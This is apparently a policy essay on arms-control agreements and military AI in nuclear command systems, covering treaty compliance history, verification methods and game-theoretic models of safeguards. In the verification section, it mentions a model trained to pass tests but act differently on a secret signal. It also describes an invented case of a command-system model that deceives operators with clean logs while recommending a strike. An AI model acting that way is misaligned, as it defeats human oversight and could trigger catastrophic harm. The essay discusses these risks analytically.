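But neither side had any right to check whether the other complied. The United States largely kept its promises. American officials have complained since at least 2004 that Russia did not finish its cuts, particularly to warheads for its ground forces. Russia has answered that it made nearly all of them, and that they were a goodwill gesture, not an obligation. Russia still has far more tactical weapons than the United States, which DiNanno called an "intolerable disadvantage" in February 2026. Putin said in 2023 that Russia had stationed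 some in Belarus.

Advocates of design measures can fairly count the 1991 reductions as a success, because each state changed its own forces without a binding agreement. But Bush asked for a response and got one, so the reductions provide little evidence about what happens when a rival ignores a state's restraint. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is a closer example, since the Soviet Union responded by building more of them.

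The 1991 reductions also came at an unusually good time, when Gorbachev needed Western help and both armies wanted to get rid of old weapons. DiNanno (2026) told the Senate in March that agreements without verification and enforcement offered only "the illusion of security". The missing Russian data support his claim, but it doesn't account for the thousands of weapons that left service.

### Hotlines, naval rules and launch notices

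The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 persuaded Washington and Moscow that they needed a faster way to exchange messages, and in 1963 they opened a teleprinter hotline. Its best-known early use came during the 1967 Middle East war. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the scene were on a rescue mission. The two countries have modernised the link several times. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that Russian officials remain committed to nuclear crisis communication with the United States.

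States that share a hotline are not obliged to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In May 2025, India and Pakistan did arrange their ceasefire in a call between senior army officers, though American diplomacy also helped.

Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The agreement requires ships to keep clear of one another, to warn of dangerous manoeuvres and not to point guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. It relies on private meetings between officers of the two navies to go through complaints, rather than on inspections. American officials said in 1983 that dangerous incidents had fallen from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s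 to about 40. Other changes in naval operations may account for part of the drop.

There is no public sign that the United States or Russia has left the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, but their behaviour has worsened. American officials said that in March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck its propeller, and they released video. Russia denied any contact. The drafters had crewed ships and aircraft in mind, and each side may feel freer to harass uncrewed ones.

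A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any test of a long-range ballistic missile. Each can easily check the other's compliance because its own satellites will detect the launch. The agreement seemed in doubt in March 2023, when a senior diplomat said that Russia had stopped sharing such notices (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia soon clarified that it would keep sending the notices required under the 1988 agreement, which does not depend on New START.

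The United States was still sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement in 2024, and Russian officials said in November 2026 that they were still committed to it. In November 2024, Russia also gave Washington a short warning before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the agreement does not cover that type of missile. The warning may have reduced alarm among the American officers who monitor missile launches.

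China has no such agreement with the United States, and it reportedly gave Washington little advance notice of a submarine-launched missile test on 6 July 2026. India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but their agreement excludes cruise missiles, so it did not cover the BrahMos that India launched by accident in 2022. A notice also helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar, and Norway's notice of a 1995 rocket launch did not reach Russia's radar operators.

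### The landmine ban under threat

The five European countries that left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026 had complied with it for years. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make or keep mines that a person's presence sets off. Finland, for example, joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. Members report each year on their stocks, but the treaty has no permanent body of inspectors.

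Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and it has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave the required six months' notice that they would leave the treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They argued that they could not give up a useful defensive weapon when the neighbour most likely to invade them had not done so. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so the threat from Russia did not by itself force the others to leave.

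Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not provide for this, and several members objected that a ban on a weapon of war is worth little if states can suspend it during a war. Ukraine answered that its invader had never accepted the ban.

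The withdrawals are good evidence for the view that agreements should bind rivals. Five law-abiding democracies decided that restraint was too dangerous when the state they feared did not share it. A nuclear-armed state that had slowed down its own warning or planning software might conclude the same in a crisis.

### The cases compared

| Agreement | Means of checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|
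| Hotline, 1963 | Each side can test the link | Compliance, still in use |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | Soviet violation, later corrected; US withdrawal in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Voluntary reports | Huge secret Soviet violation; US says Russia continues it, Russia denies this |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Meetings between navies | Fewer incidents; no announced withdrawal |
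| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspections until 2001, then satellites and other intelligence | 2,692 missiles destroyed; probable secret Russian violation; US withdrawal in 2019 |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Satellites see the launch | Compliance, still in use |
| Reciprocal reductions, 1991 | None agreed | Very large cuts; dispute over whether Russia finished |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Inspections | Declared stockpiles destroyed; secret violation by Syria, and by Russia according to the US |
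| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Yearly reports | Five withdrawals in 2025–26; Ukrainian suspension |
| New START, 2010 | Inspections until 2020, data until 2023 | Limits mostly kept; Russian suspension; expiry in 2026 |

The worst secret violations occurred where inspectors could not look. The Soviet biological programme was not subject to inspection, Russia apparently tested the 9M729 after INF inspections had ended, and Syria hid chemicals it had never declared. Governments complied much better with limits on weapons that inspectors could count. This may be partly because states accept inspections most readily for weapons they are already willing to give up.

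None of the three nuclear treaties in the table is still in force. The United States openly withdrew from two, and the third expired. Most of the alleged cheating was by Russia and the Soviet Union, while nearly all the formal withdrawals were by the United States and its allies. But Western governments made most of the accusations and published most of the evidence, so violations by Western states may be under-represented.

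Hotlines and launch notices have lasted through invasions, sanctions and the collapse of larger treaties. They benefit both sides even when relations are hostile, and they require almost nothing of either. For that reason they also restrain very little, since a state can comply with all of them and still double its arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports that SIPRI's 2026 yearbook found both deployed weapons and stockpiles growing.

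A different selection of cases would give a different impression, because this one favours famous agreements, and treaties often become famous because they failed. Including the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the 1967 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, would improve the record, although American intelligence now says that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Including the Non-Proliferation Treaty would add well over a hundred countries that never built a bomb, but also North Korea, which according to the State Department was already violating the treaty when it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

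Most of the cases also involve Washington and Moscow, which had decades of practice in negotiating with each other, so the cases are a weaker guide to China, which has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear forces. The list also leaves out agreements that governments considered but never signed, often because they expected cheating. If those governments were right, the record of signed agreements makes states look more trustworthy than they are.

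Even perfect compliance would not prove that an agreement had changed anything, because a state may promise only what it already intended to do. Statistical studies try to separate a treaty's effect from those existing intentions by comparing many treaties, but some of these cases also offer clues. Russia stayed in START after the United States left the ABM Treaty, although it could have used the American withdrawal as an excuse to leave. Within weeks of leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a missile of the kind the treaty had banned, which suggests that the treaty had constrained it.

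## When do arms-control agreements hold, and would one on AI?

Scholars disagree about why states kept their arms-control promises, even when they agree about which ones were kept. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram and Antonia Chayes, lawyers who had both served in the US government, argued that states keep most of their agreements most of the time. They reasoned that governments sign treaties that suit them, and that officials find it easier to follow an agreed rule than to keep reopening the question. When states fall short, they argued, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and the fact that large tasks take years. The Chayeses therefore favoured reporting, discussion and practical help over sanctions.

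Chemical disarmament fits this account well. The United States and Russia both missed a 2012 deadline for destroying their stockpiles, largely because the work was slow, dangerous and expensive. Both finished later, Russia with foreign help. But the account cannot explain the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people in disguised laboratories. A violation like that is deliberate and does not result from a vague treaty.

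George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance may show only that treaties require little. If no car on a road can go faster than 90 kilometres an hour, every driver will obey a speed limit of 100, but the limit will change nothing. They called a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the more severe the punishment has to be to deter it.

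The launch notices that Washington and Moscow still exchange are shallow in this sense. The INF Treaty was deep, because both countries destroyed missiles they would probably have kept, and it held for about two decades before the alleged Russian tests. Deep agreements can therefore last, but this one had inspectors for much of that time, and each side could have rebuilt its missiles if the other cheated. The Biden-Xi statement on human control is very shallow, since neither government appeared to want automated launch.

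### What the statistics show

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the arms-control agreement that researchers have studied most for how much it changes what countries do. No country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. But countries that never wanted a bomb had little reason not to join, so the treaty may not be why they don't have one.

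In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem by estimating how likely each country was to join in a given year, based on its circumstances, and then comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. By their estimate, a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. Of 13 earlier studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

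CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that, so researchers may match it with a government that doesn't want one. Few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of cases can change a result. But the hidden differences between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The treaty probably did restrain some countries, though the sixfold difference may overstate its effect.

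A treaty that fails to stop a country from building a weapon can still give other countries warning. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that people who cite North Korea's bomb as proof that the NPT failed overlook how the treaty and its inspectors help with detection.

Treaties in general do much worse. For their 2022 review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, according to an interview with Hoffman in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, which covered 53 treaties. Agreements on trade and finance had their intended effects, but those on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises and maritime affairs had no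 measurable effect on average.

Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. These findings weaken the Chayeses' case for such procedures and support Downs and his colleagues. The same review found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing rather than at ratification or entry into force, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from negotiating.

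The review is a weak guide to nuclear agreements between rivals because it left out treaties between only two countries, such as the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. It found no effect on average, but a few treaties could still work, possibly including the NPT. Its finding about enforcement still suggests that a worldwide declaration on nuclear AI, with no penalty for breaking it, would probably change little by itself.

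### Why states refuse inspection

States often refuse inspections that could remove the fear of cheating because inspectors would also learn military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out and guarded. Any agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to make cheating not worthwhile, but that does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

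Their model makes the first requirement precise. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, suppose that a state trying to arm in secret has a chance *a* of succeeding each month, and that if it does not succeed, its rival has a chance *m* of detecting the attempt. The attempt costs *k* a month. Success is worth *G* compared with being caught and punished, and *S* is what the deal saves the two sides by sparing them an arms race or a war, which is the most that the cheater can lose. The deal can hold if:

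(*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*)*S* ≥ *aG* − *k*

The left side is the chance that the cheating comes to light, through either success or detection, multiplied by the loss that follows. The right side is the expected gain from a month of cheating. The following examples use invented values of 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 0.5 for *k*. If a weapon takes years to build and has a 2% chance of success each month, the rival needs only a 3% monthly chance of detection. If the chance of success is 10% a month, the rival needs a 39% chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman draw the same contrast between warships, which are large, slow to build and easy to tell from civilian vessels, and cyber weapons, which are none of these. Military AI is much more like a cyber weapon.

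History provides some support for the model. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyard, but not armies or air forces. Checking those would have required inspections, which British officials feared would reveal how few supplies they had. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their missile forces. They reached a similar deal in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count silos.

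Iraq shows how fear of spying can undermine arms inspections. It had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003, but it had obstructed inspectors for years, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so an inspection that settled questions about the weapons would also have exposed his security arrangements. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him.

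States can sometimes reduce the risk that inspections will expose military secrets. In the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then realised it could not accept them itself. The final deal allowed close inspection at fewer places and used a sensor that identified a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. But Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspectors partly to hide waste and incompetence. So armed forces may say that inspection would endanger the country when it would only embarrass them, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the difference.

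Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could do the checking, and that better sensors could reduce the need for access. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cautions that better monitoring technology does not always make agreement easier, because a rival can use the same information against the state it is watching. A satellite network that could count every mobile launcher would be very useful for verifying a treaty, but also for planning a first strike.

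### Conditions from past weapons bans

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from ancient poisons to cluster bombs. They conclude that restraint is most likely when:

- the weapon has little military value compared with the suffering or instability it causes
- a simple line separates what states may do from what they may not
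- armed forces can obey the rule under real conditions
- each state can observe whether the others comply
- only a few countries need to agree

Whether an arms-control agreement holds depends most on the military value of the weapon it restricts. States have kept to the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, partly because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Nuclear weapons do far more harm, but the states that have them find them too useful to give up.

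Simple, total bans have lasted longer than partial ones. Before the Second World War, states tried to restrict how submarines and bombers could attack, but the restrictions collapsed in wartime because crews could not follow them without endangering themselves or losing their targets. Complicated rules have worked mainly between two countries in peacetime, as in the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow.

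Scharre and Lamberth think that an agreement's legal status makes almost no difference, because states have broken binding treaties and kept informal arrangements. They give more weight to the fear that a rival will respond in kind. This is consistent with the 2022 review's finding that enforcement helps, because a rival's ability to retaliate is itself a form of enforcement. A political commitment could therefore work as well as a treaty, provided that each side would lose something if the other stopped complying.

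These conditions were drawn from the cases they explain, so their fit with those cases is not an independent test. The first condition is also hard to apply in advance. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing one. The conditions are still useful for comparing proposals, and none of them requires friendly relations. A War on the Rocks study of past negotiations also found that arms control is possible when relations are tense.

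### Three possible agreements on AI

AI as a whole would fail these tests. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". States would have to agree on something much narrower. The table gives rough judgments about three candidates:

| | No machine authority to launch | No AI in specified NC3 functions | No AI-guided attack on nuclear command systems |
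|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival could observe | Almost nothing before a launch | Almost nothing without access to the software | The attack, but probably not whether AI guided it |
| How fast a party could cheat | Probably weeks or months, since it would have to connect software to launch equipment | Possibly hours, through a software update | Minutes, if it had prepared in secret |
| What cheating would gain | Very little for most states | Perhaps a few minutes, or a belief that it had gained them | Possibly a decisive advantage in a war |

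The strongest arguments for a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons are that states would give up little military value and that the rule is simple. It would also be easy to obey, because armed forces already leave these decisions to people. Scharre and Lamberth advise that rules for new technology should refer to a weapon's purpose, since nobody can predict the technical details. A ban on any software "that can start or authorise a launch" would therefore last longer than one that names a particular kind of model.

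States that fear losing their leaders to a first strike would be the most tempted to break this promise. A state that wanted automated retaliation as a deterrent would have a reason to reveal it, since a secret system can't deter anyone. But this incentive is not a reliable safeguard. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, perhaps because the system was mainly meant to reassure Soviet leaders.

A ban on AI in specified NC3 functions would be much deeper. It might cover merging warning data, assigning a confidence level to an attack warning and ranking options for a leader. Errors in these tasks could mislead a president, so the ban could reduce the risk far more than a ban on machine launch, but it would be the hardest of the three to monitor.

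The first difficulty would be agreeing on what to restrict. According to Su and colleagues, China uses the term NC3 mainly for the software and applications in its technical command systems, while the American definition covers everything from situational awareness to planning and force management. The Pentagon is also integrating its nuclear and conventional systems, so the boundary between their software is likely to shift. Negotiators could list tasks instead of using the term "NC3", but they would still have to decide when a statistical program that filters radar noise counts as AI. The Chayeses would recommend a standing commission for such disputes, like the one that handled complaints under the ABM Treaty.

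A government could cheat on this ban quickly, and its rival might never find out. The gain might be small, because saving a few minutes of analysis would rarely decide a nuclear war. But as with submarine-tracking software, fear of a rival's advantage could undermine the agreement even if the advantage were imaginary. A secure second-strike capability would limit this fear.

A great advantage of an agreement not to attack nuclear command systems is that violations would be hard to hide. A destroyed radar or satellite is obvious, though its owner may need time to identify the attacker, and a cyberattack could go unnoticed for longer. Each party would also risk losing its own command systems, so the threat of retaliation in kind would be strong.

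Limiting such a ban to "AI-guided" attacks would weaken it. The victim could not tell from the wreckage whether software had picked the target, and an attack planned entirely by people would be just as dangerous. A ban on all attacks against a list of sites and satellites would be clearer, but a state would have to tell its rival where some of its most important systems are. Many of these systems also serve conventional forces, so an enemy losing a war would be under heavy pressure to strike them. The old limits on submarines and bombers failed under similar pressure.

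More countries would have to join this agreement than the other two. Su and colleagues point out that AI-enabled conventional weapons give even states without nuclear weapons a way to disrupt a nuclear power's forces, as Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian early-warning radar suggest. A Ukrainian government fighting for survival would have little reason to abide by an agreement between the United States and Russia.

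States can protect their command systems without an agreement, but the protection may create new dangers. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi give the example of a Chinese early-warning system that would let China launch its missiles before an attack destroyed them, but might mistake an American missile test for an attack. They therefore see arms control, in the broad sense that includes any military cooperation between potential enemies, as a promising way to manage the risk.

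### How could anyone check?

Specialists have suggested several ways to verify limits on military AI, drawing on nuclear inspection, computer security and the regulation of civilian AI. Most of these methods have not been worked out in detail.

The simplest is a demonstration of procedure. Officers from one country would visit a mock command post in another and watch a drill in which an alert arrives, people assess it, and two officers authenticate an order and turn their keys. The hosts could then switch off their analytical software and repeat the drill to show that the system works without it. The visitors would learn the procedure and could ask about odd steps, but they could not tell whether the real command post follows it or whether some other program is feeding the screens. A realistic drill would also reveal how long each step takes, which would help an enemy plan an attack.

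A tamper-evident log would cover real operations. Each time the warning software produced an assessment, a computer would record the time, the output and what the operators did. It would calculate a fingerprint of the record, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter. Each fingerprint would depend on the one before it, so nobody could change an old entry without changing every later fingerprint. Every day the state would send its rival the latest fingerprint, which would reveal nothing about the log's contents. Months later the rival could ask to see a particular entry and check it against the fingerprint it already held.

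Such a log can prove that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that the record was true or complete when it was made. An operator could consult a second, unrecorded program, or approve every output without reading it. The most important entries, those from real alarms, would also show a rival what the sensors can and cannot detect, so a state would probably refuse to share them.

Inspecting the model itself would require more secrecy. A state might register a fingerprint of its warning software and then load a copy onto a sealed, offline computer that both countries had examined. The computer would run agreed tests, such as thousands of simulated satellite readings with no supporting radar data, to check whether the software ever reported high confidence. The computer would display only "pass" or "fail" and then erase everything. The INF sensor similarly gave inspectors only the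 one fact they needed.

This method has several weak points. The host might fear that the computer contained a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors might fear that the host had tampered with it. Inspectors would need to return to the command post to confirm that the software there had the registered fingerprint, and they would have to repeat the process after every update. A developer could train a model to behave well in tests but differently after receiving a secret signal. To verify a total ban on AI in some function, inspectors would have to prove that no AI was being used for it, and the host could evade them by running the AI on a nearby laptop.

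Computing hardware is easier to find than software. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use a lot of electricity. States could declare their chips and let inspectors count them. The chips could also keep records of their work, which inspectors would compare with what the owner had declared. But a program that classifies radar tracks may be small enough to run on an ordinary server. A state could also train a large model in a civilian data centre and copy it to a military one. Hardware monitoring might therefore help limit very large military models, but it would probably miss much of the software that matters for early warning.

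Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring only military computing, which would interfere less with civilian industry. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but say researchers still need to test this. They also want governments to agree on which parts of a system to share for inspection, such as its code, training data or logs.

### Why present methods fall short

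Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that none of today's methods would support a serious agreement on military AI. Nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities, such as neutron counts, that a trained expert from any country can check against an accepted standard. No comparable measurement can show that a model will not recommend a catastrophic escalation. Interpretability research has not produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept, and the trusted computer that a sealed inspection would need does not yet exist.

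They describe an invented case in which a nuclear command system displays perfect records of secure checks with an ally. In fact, the model ignores what the ally has confirmed, uses unauthorised threat assessments, and recommends a pre-emptive strike while appearing to advise restraint. The case assumes a model that deceives its operators, which is more extreme than the errors most specialists worry about. But a model that was merely wrong could leave equally clean records, so the objection to relying on logs applies even without deception.

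The closest historical parallel Fujimoto and Benz draw is with the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments have never agreed on an inspection system for it, because many private organisations do the research, the skills have spread around the world, and the same work can serve medicine or war. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder still, since software is intangible and changes quickly. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the underlying dilemma for technology in general: states may want to restrict its military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones.

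*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* also stresses how hard it would be to verify limits on AI, and recommends that states manage the risk through limits they impose on themselves. This is sensible advice about a ban on AI in warning or planning, at least for now. It would be too pessimistic if applied to every agreement, because checking the conditions in which people use a model is much easier than predicting what the model will do. An inspector could see whether a warning centre has a separate screen for raw radar data, or a second team that works without the software. A state could still ignore the screen in a crisis, but it could not remove it without risking discovery at the next visit.

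### Agreements that need no inspectors

States have also kept agreements without formal verification. Scharre and Lamberth mention the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using poison gas. Armies needed no inspectors because they could see how their enemies were fighting. A ban on attacking nuclear command systems could work the same way, since the victim would usually discover the violation.

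Under Coe and Vaynman's formula, a deal can also hold without monitoring if successfully arming is worth no more to a cheater than the deal itself (*G* is no larger than *S*). But the model assumes that everyone soon learns when a state has successfully armed, which is truer of a new missile than of new software. A cheater that could keep its secret forever would lose nothing by cheating, so an unmonitored promise about software is safe only when breaking it brings almost no advantage.

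A ban on giving machines the authority to launch nuclear weapons comes close to meeting that standard. A state that secretly broke the ban would put itself in danger from its own software, and its rival would gain nothing by doing the same. If the United States discovered that Russia had broken the ban, it would have good reason to protest and to make its own forces harder to destroy, but no reason to automate its own launch decisions.

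A ban on AI in warning or planning might not hold, because a government that suspects cheating may want the same software for itself. An unverified promise could still give officials common terms and a reason to meet. Fujimoto and Benz note that confidence-building measures may work better than formal limits for now, since governments are still working out how they want to use AI. But a general who believes that a rival's software works faster could not check whether the rival had kept its promise.

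## Can one state's safeguards work without an agreement?

A government can improve its own software even if it cannot inspect its rival's. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues for design safeguards on this basis. A state can reduce the danger from its own AI, such as a warning program that gives leaders false confidence, by choosing carefully where to use it. Reducing the danger from a rival's AI, such as a system that finds submarines, would require the rival to show restraint too, and Lin thinks no inspection could confirm that.

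### What a state can do alone

A state can start on its own safeguards long before it could conclude an agreement. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, American and Chinese experts held unofficial talks for five years before Biden and Xi affirmed human control in a single sentence. The latest American fail-safe review took at most about three years, from Congress's order to the final briefing.

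These safeguards also serve the state that adopts them. A false warning could lead a US president into a war that destroys the country, so the United States has reason to guard against that whatever Russia does. Leaders who care mainly about their own power also have reason not to let machines order a launch. AI Frontiers gives the example of China's "Chairman Responsibility System", under which only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order the use of nuclear weapons.

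The collapse of a treaty does not undo a state's own safeguards either. The expiry of New START, for example, gave neither the United States nor Russia any reason to remove the locks from its warheads.

A state acting alone can also keep AI where it helps. Lin suggests using software to recognise authorised staff by the way they walk, and to monitor people who handle nuclear weapons so that a human reviewer learns quickly of money troubles or drug use. A broad ban on AI in NC3 might rule out such tools.

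### What a state's own safeguards leave out

The first argument against relying on design is competition between states. The American, Chinese and Russian armed forces want AI to give them what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage", according to the Arms Control Association. An officer who believes that a rival can decide in three minutes will find it hard to defend a rule that adds three minutes of delay. Xiao Qian, a Chinese contributor to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, sees many features of a security dilemma in the AI rivalry between Washington and Beijing. The political scientist John Herz proposed this term in 1950 for situations where each state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure.

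A safeguard that other states cannot see does not ease this fear. If the Pentagon slowed its warning software, Chinese planners could not tell and would probably prepare for the faster version. Sun Chenghao, another Chinese contributor to the same collection, argues that states must be able to demonstrate human control, because the person nominally in charge of a system often gives only formal approval.

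A later government can also remove a safeguard. The Trump administration has paid little attention to the Political Declaration it inherited from Biden. But in May 2026 it reaffirmed that a human would stay "in the loop" in informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Governments can leave treaties too, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty. How long a safeguard lasts may depend more on its form than on whether another state has agreed to it. A president can change a written policy in a day, but removing a lock inside a warhead would require rebuilding the weapon.

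The most serious objection is that a state's own safeguards do not fix a rival's faulty system. Suppose the United States and Russia each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of launching at the other by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken launch is then about 1 in 500 a year. Perfect American safeguards would cut this only to 1 in 1,000, the risk of a mistaken Russian launch. The United States could offer Russia its safeguards, as it once advised France on locks, but Russia would have to accept them.

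### Three games of safe or fast

Each of these arguments is right about some safeguards and wrong about others. Simple game theory helps to show which. Suppose two rival states each choose to be "safe" or "fast". A safe state adopts a safeguard that loses it some time or military advantage, and a fast state does not. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how much one state values each outcome. The other state's values are the same with the roles reversed.

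| Game | Both safe | Safe against a fast rival | Fast against a safe rival | Both fast | What each state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Chooses safe whatever the rival does |
| Assurance | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Does what it expects the rival to do |
| Temptation | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Chooses fast whatever the rival does |

In the self-interest game, a state that faces a safe rival gets 4 by being safe and 3 by being fast. If the rival is fast, the state gets 2 by being safe and 1 by being fast. Being safe is better in both cases, so neither side needs a promise from the other. Weapon locks, the two-person rule and fail-safe reviews probably fit this game. The United States fitted locks to its weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise, because an unlocked weapon in Germany endangered Americans whatever Moscow did. For most states, keeping AI out of launch functions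 seems to fit this game too.

In the assurance game, being safe is still better if the rival is safe (4 against 3), but a state that is safe while its rival is fast gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by being fast. Both states would prefer that both be safe, but each may choose to be fast because it fears the other will. If *p* is a state's estimate of the chance that its rival is safe, being safe is worth 4*p* on average and being fast is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so being safe is better only if *p* is above one half. The worse it is to be safe against a fast rival, the more confident a state must be that its rival is safe. If that outcome were worth −3 instead of 0, the state would need to be more than 80% sure.

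A state with only a few dozen launchers at known sites faces an assurance game when it considers using warning software that defaults to delay or storing warheads apart from missiles. It might gladly accept a slower posture if its rival did the same, but it could lose its whole arsenal if it alone slowed down.

The temptation game is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is safe, a state gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being safe. If its rival is fast, it gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being safe. Both states therefore choose fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were safe. Reassurance does not help, because a state that is certain its rival will be safe still does better by being fast. An agreement would have to impose a penalty for cheating that outweighs the one point gained. If a violation had only a 25% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to be more than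 four points.

Software for tracking submarines and mobile launchers, or for planning strikes on an enemy's command posts, probably belongs in the temptation game. These tools offer a real advantage in war, and a navy that gave up tracking would still have to worry about its own submarines being tracked. Lin's argument about verification matters most here, since the penalty works only if someone detects the cheating. Agreements are most needed for these tools, but they are also hardest to check. Limits on equipment that others can observe, such as large arrays of underwater sensors, might be more practical than limits on software.

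Rival states do not always face the same payoffs. A president with submarines at sea can accept a few minutes' delay out of self-interest, whereas a leader with a small arsenal may need assurance first. The podcast ChinaTalk advertised its episode *Nukes and AI* as explaining why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. If that is right, American restraint will not produce Russian restraint. The United States would still be wise to adopt safeguards on its own, but its payoff would be 2 when it could have been 4, so it would still gain from an agreement.

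A state can sometimes change the game by itself by building a force that can survive an attack. This might raise the value of being safe against a fast rival from 0 to 2, which would turn the assurance game into the self-interest game. For a state that can afford it, this may be a better use of money than years of talks. But if its rival learned to track its submarines, the value would fall back towards 0. A state's willingness to slow its own systems can therefore depend on whether its rival limits a technology it is tempted to pursue.

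Leaders may also misjudge which game they are in. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show that people who want countries to race to build AI as capable as the best human experts treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They caution that only the order of the payoffs in such a game means much, and they dispute that order. They argue that supporters of the race overstate the gains from winning, understate the danger of racing and forget that one country's choice influences the other's. They are not writing about nuclear command, but generals could make the same mistake. If saving a few minutes is worth less than generals think, and faulty software is more dangerous, a state may be better off when both sides choose safe systems than when it alone chooses a fast one. Each side would then need assurance that the other will also choose safety, which is easier to provide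 than enforcement.

### Automated launch as a threat

The claim that self-interest will stop leaders from automating launch orders assumes that automation brings them little benefit. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automation might benefit them greatly by making nuclear threats more effective.

A nuclear-armed country may assume that a threat against it is a bluff, because carrying out the threat would invite destruction in return. Theorists compare such a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Using numbers like those above, each driver might get 3 if both swerve, 2 for swerving alone, 4 for driving straight while the other swerves, and 1 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other to choose between swerving, for 2, and crashing, for 1. Handing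 the launch decision to a computer could have the same effect, since fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching.

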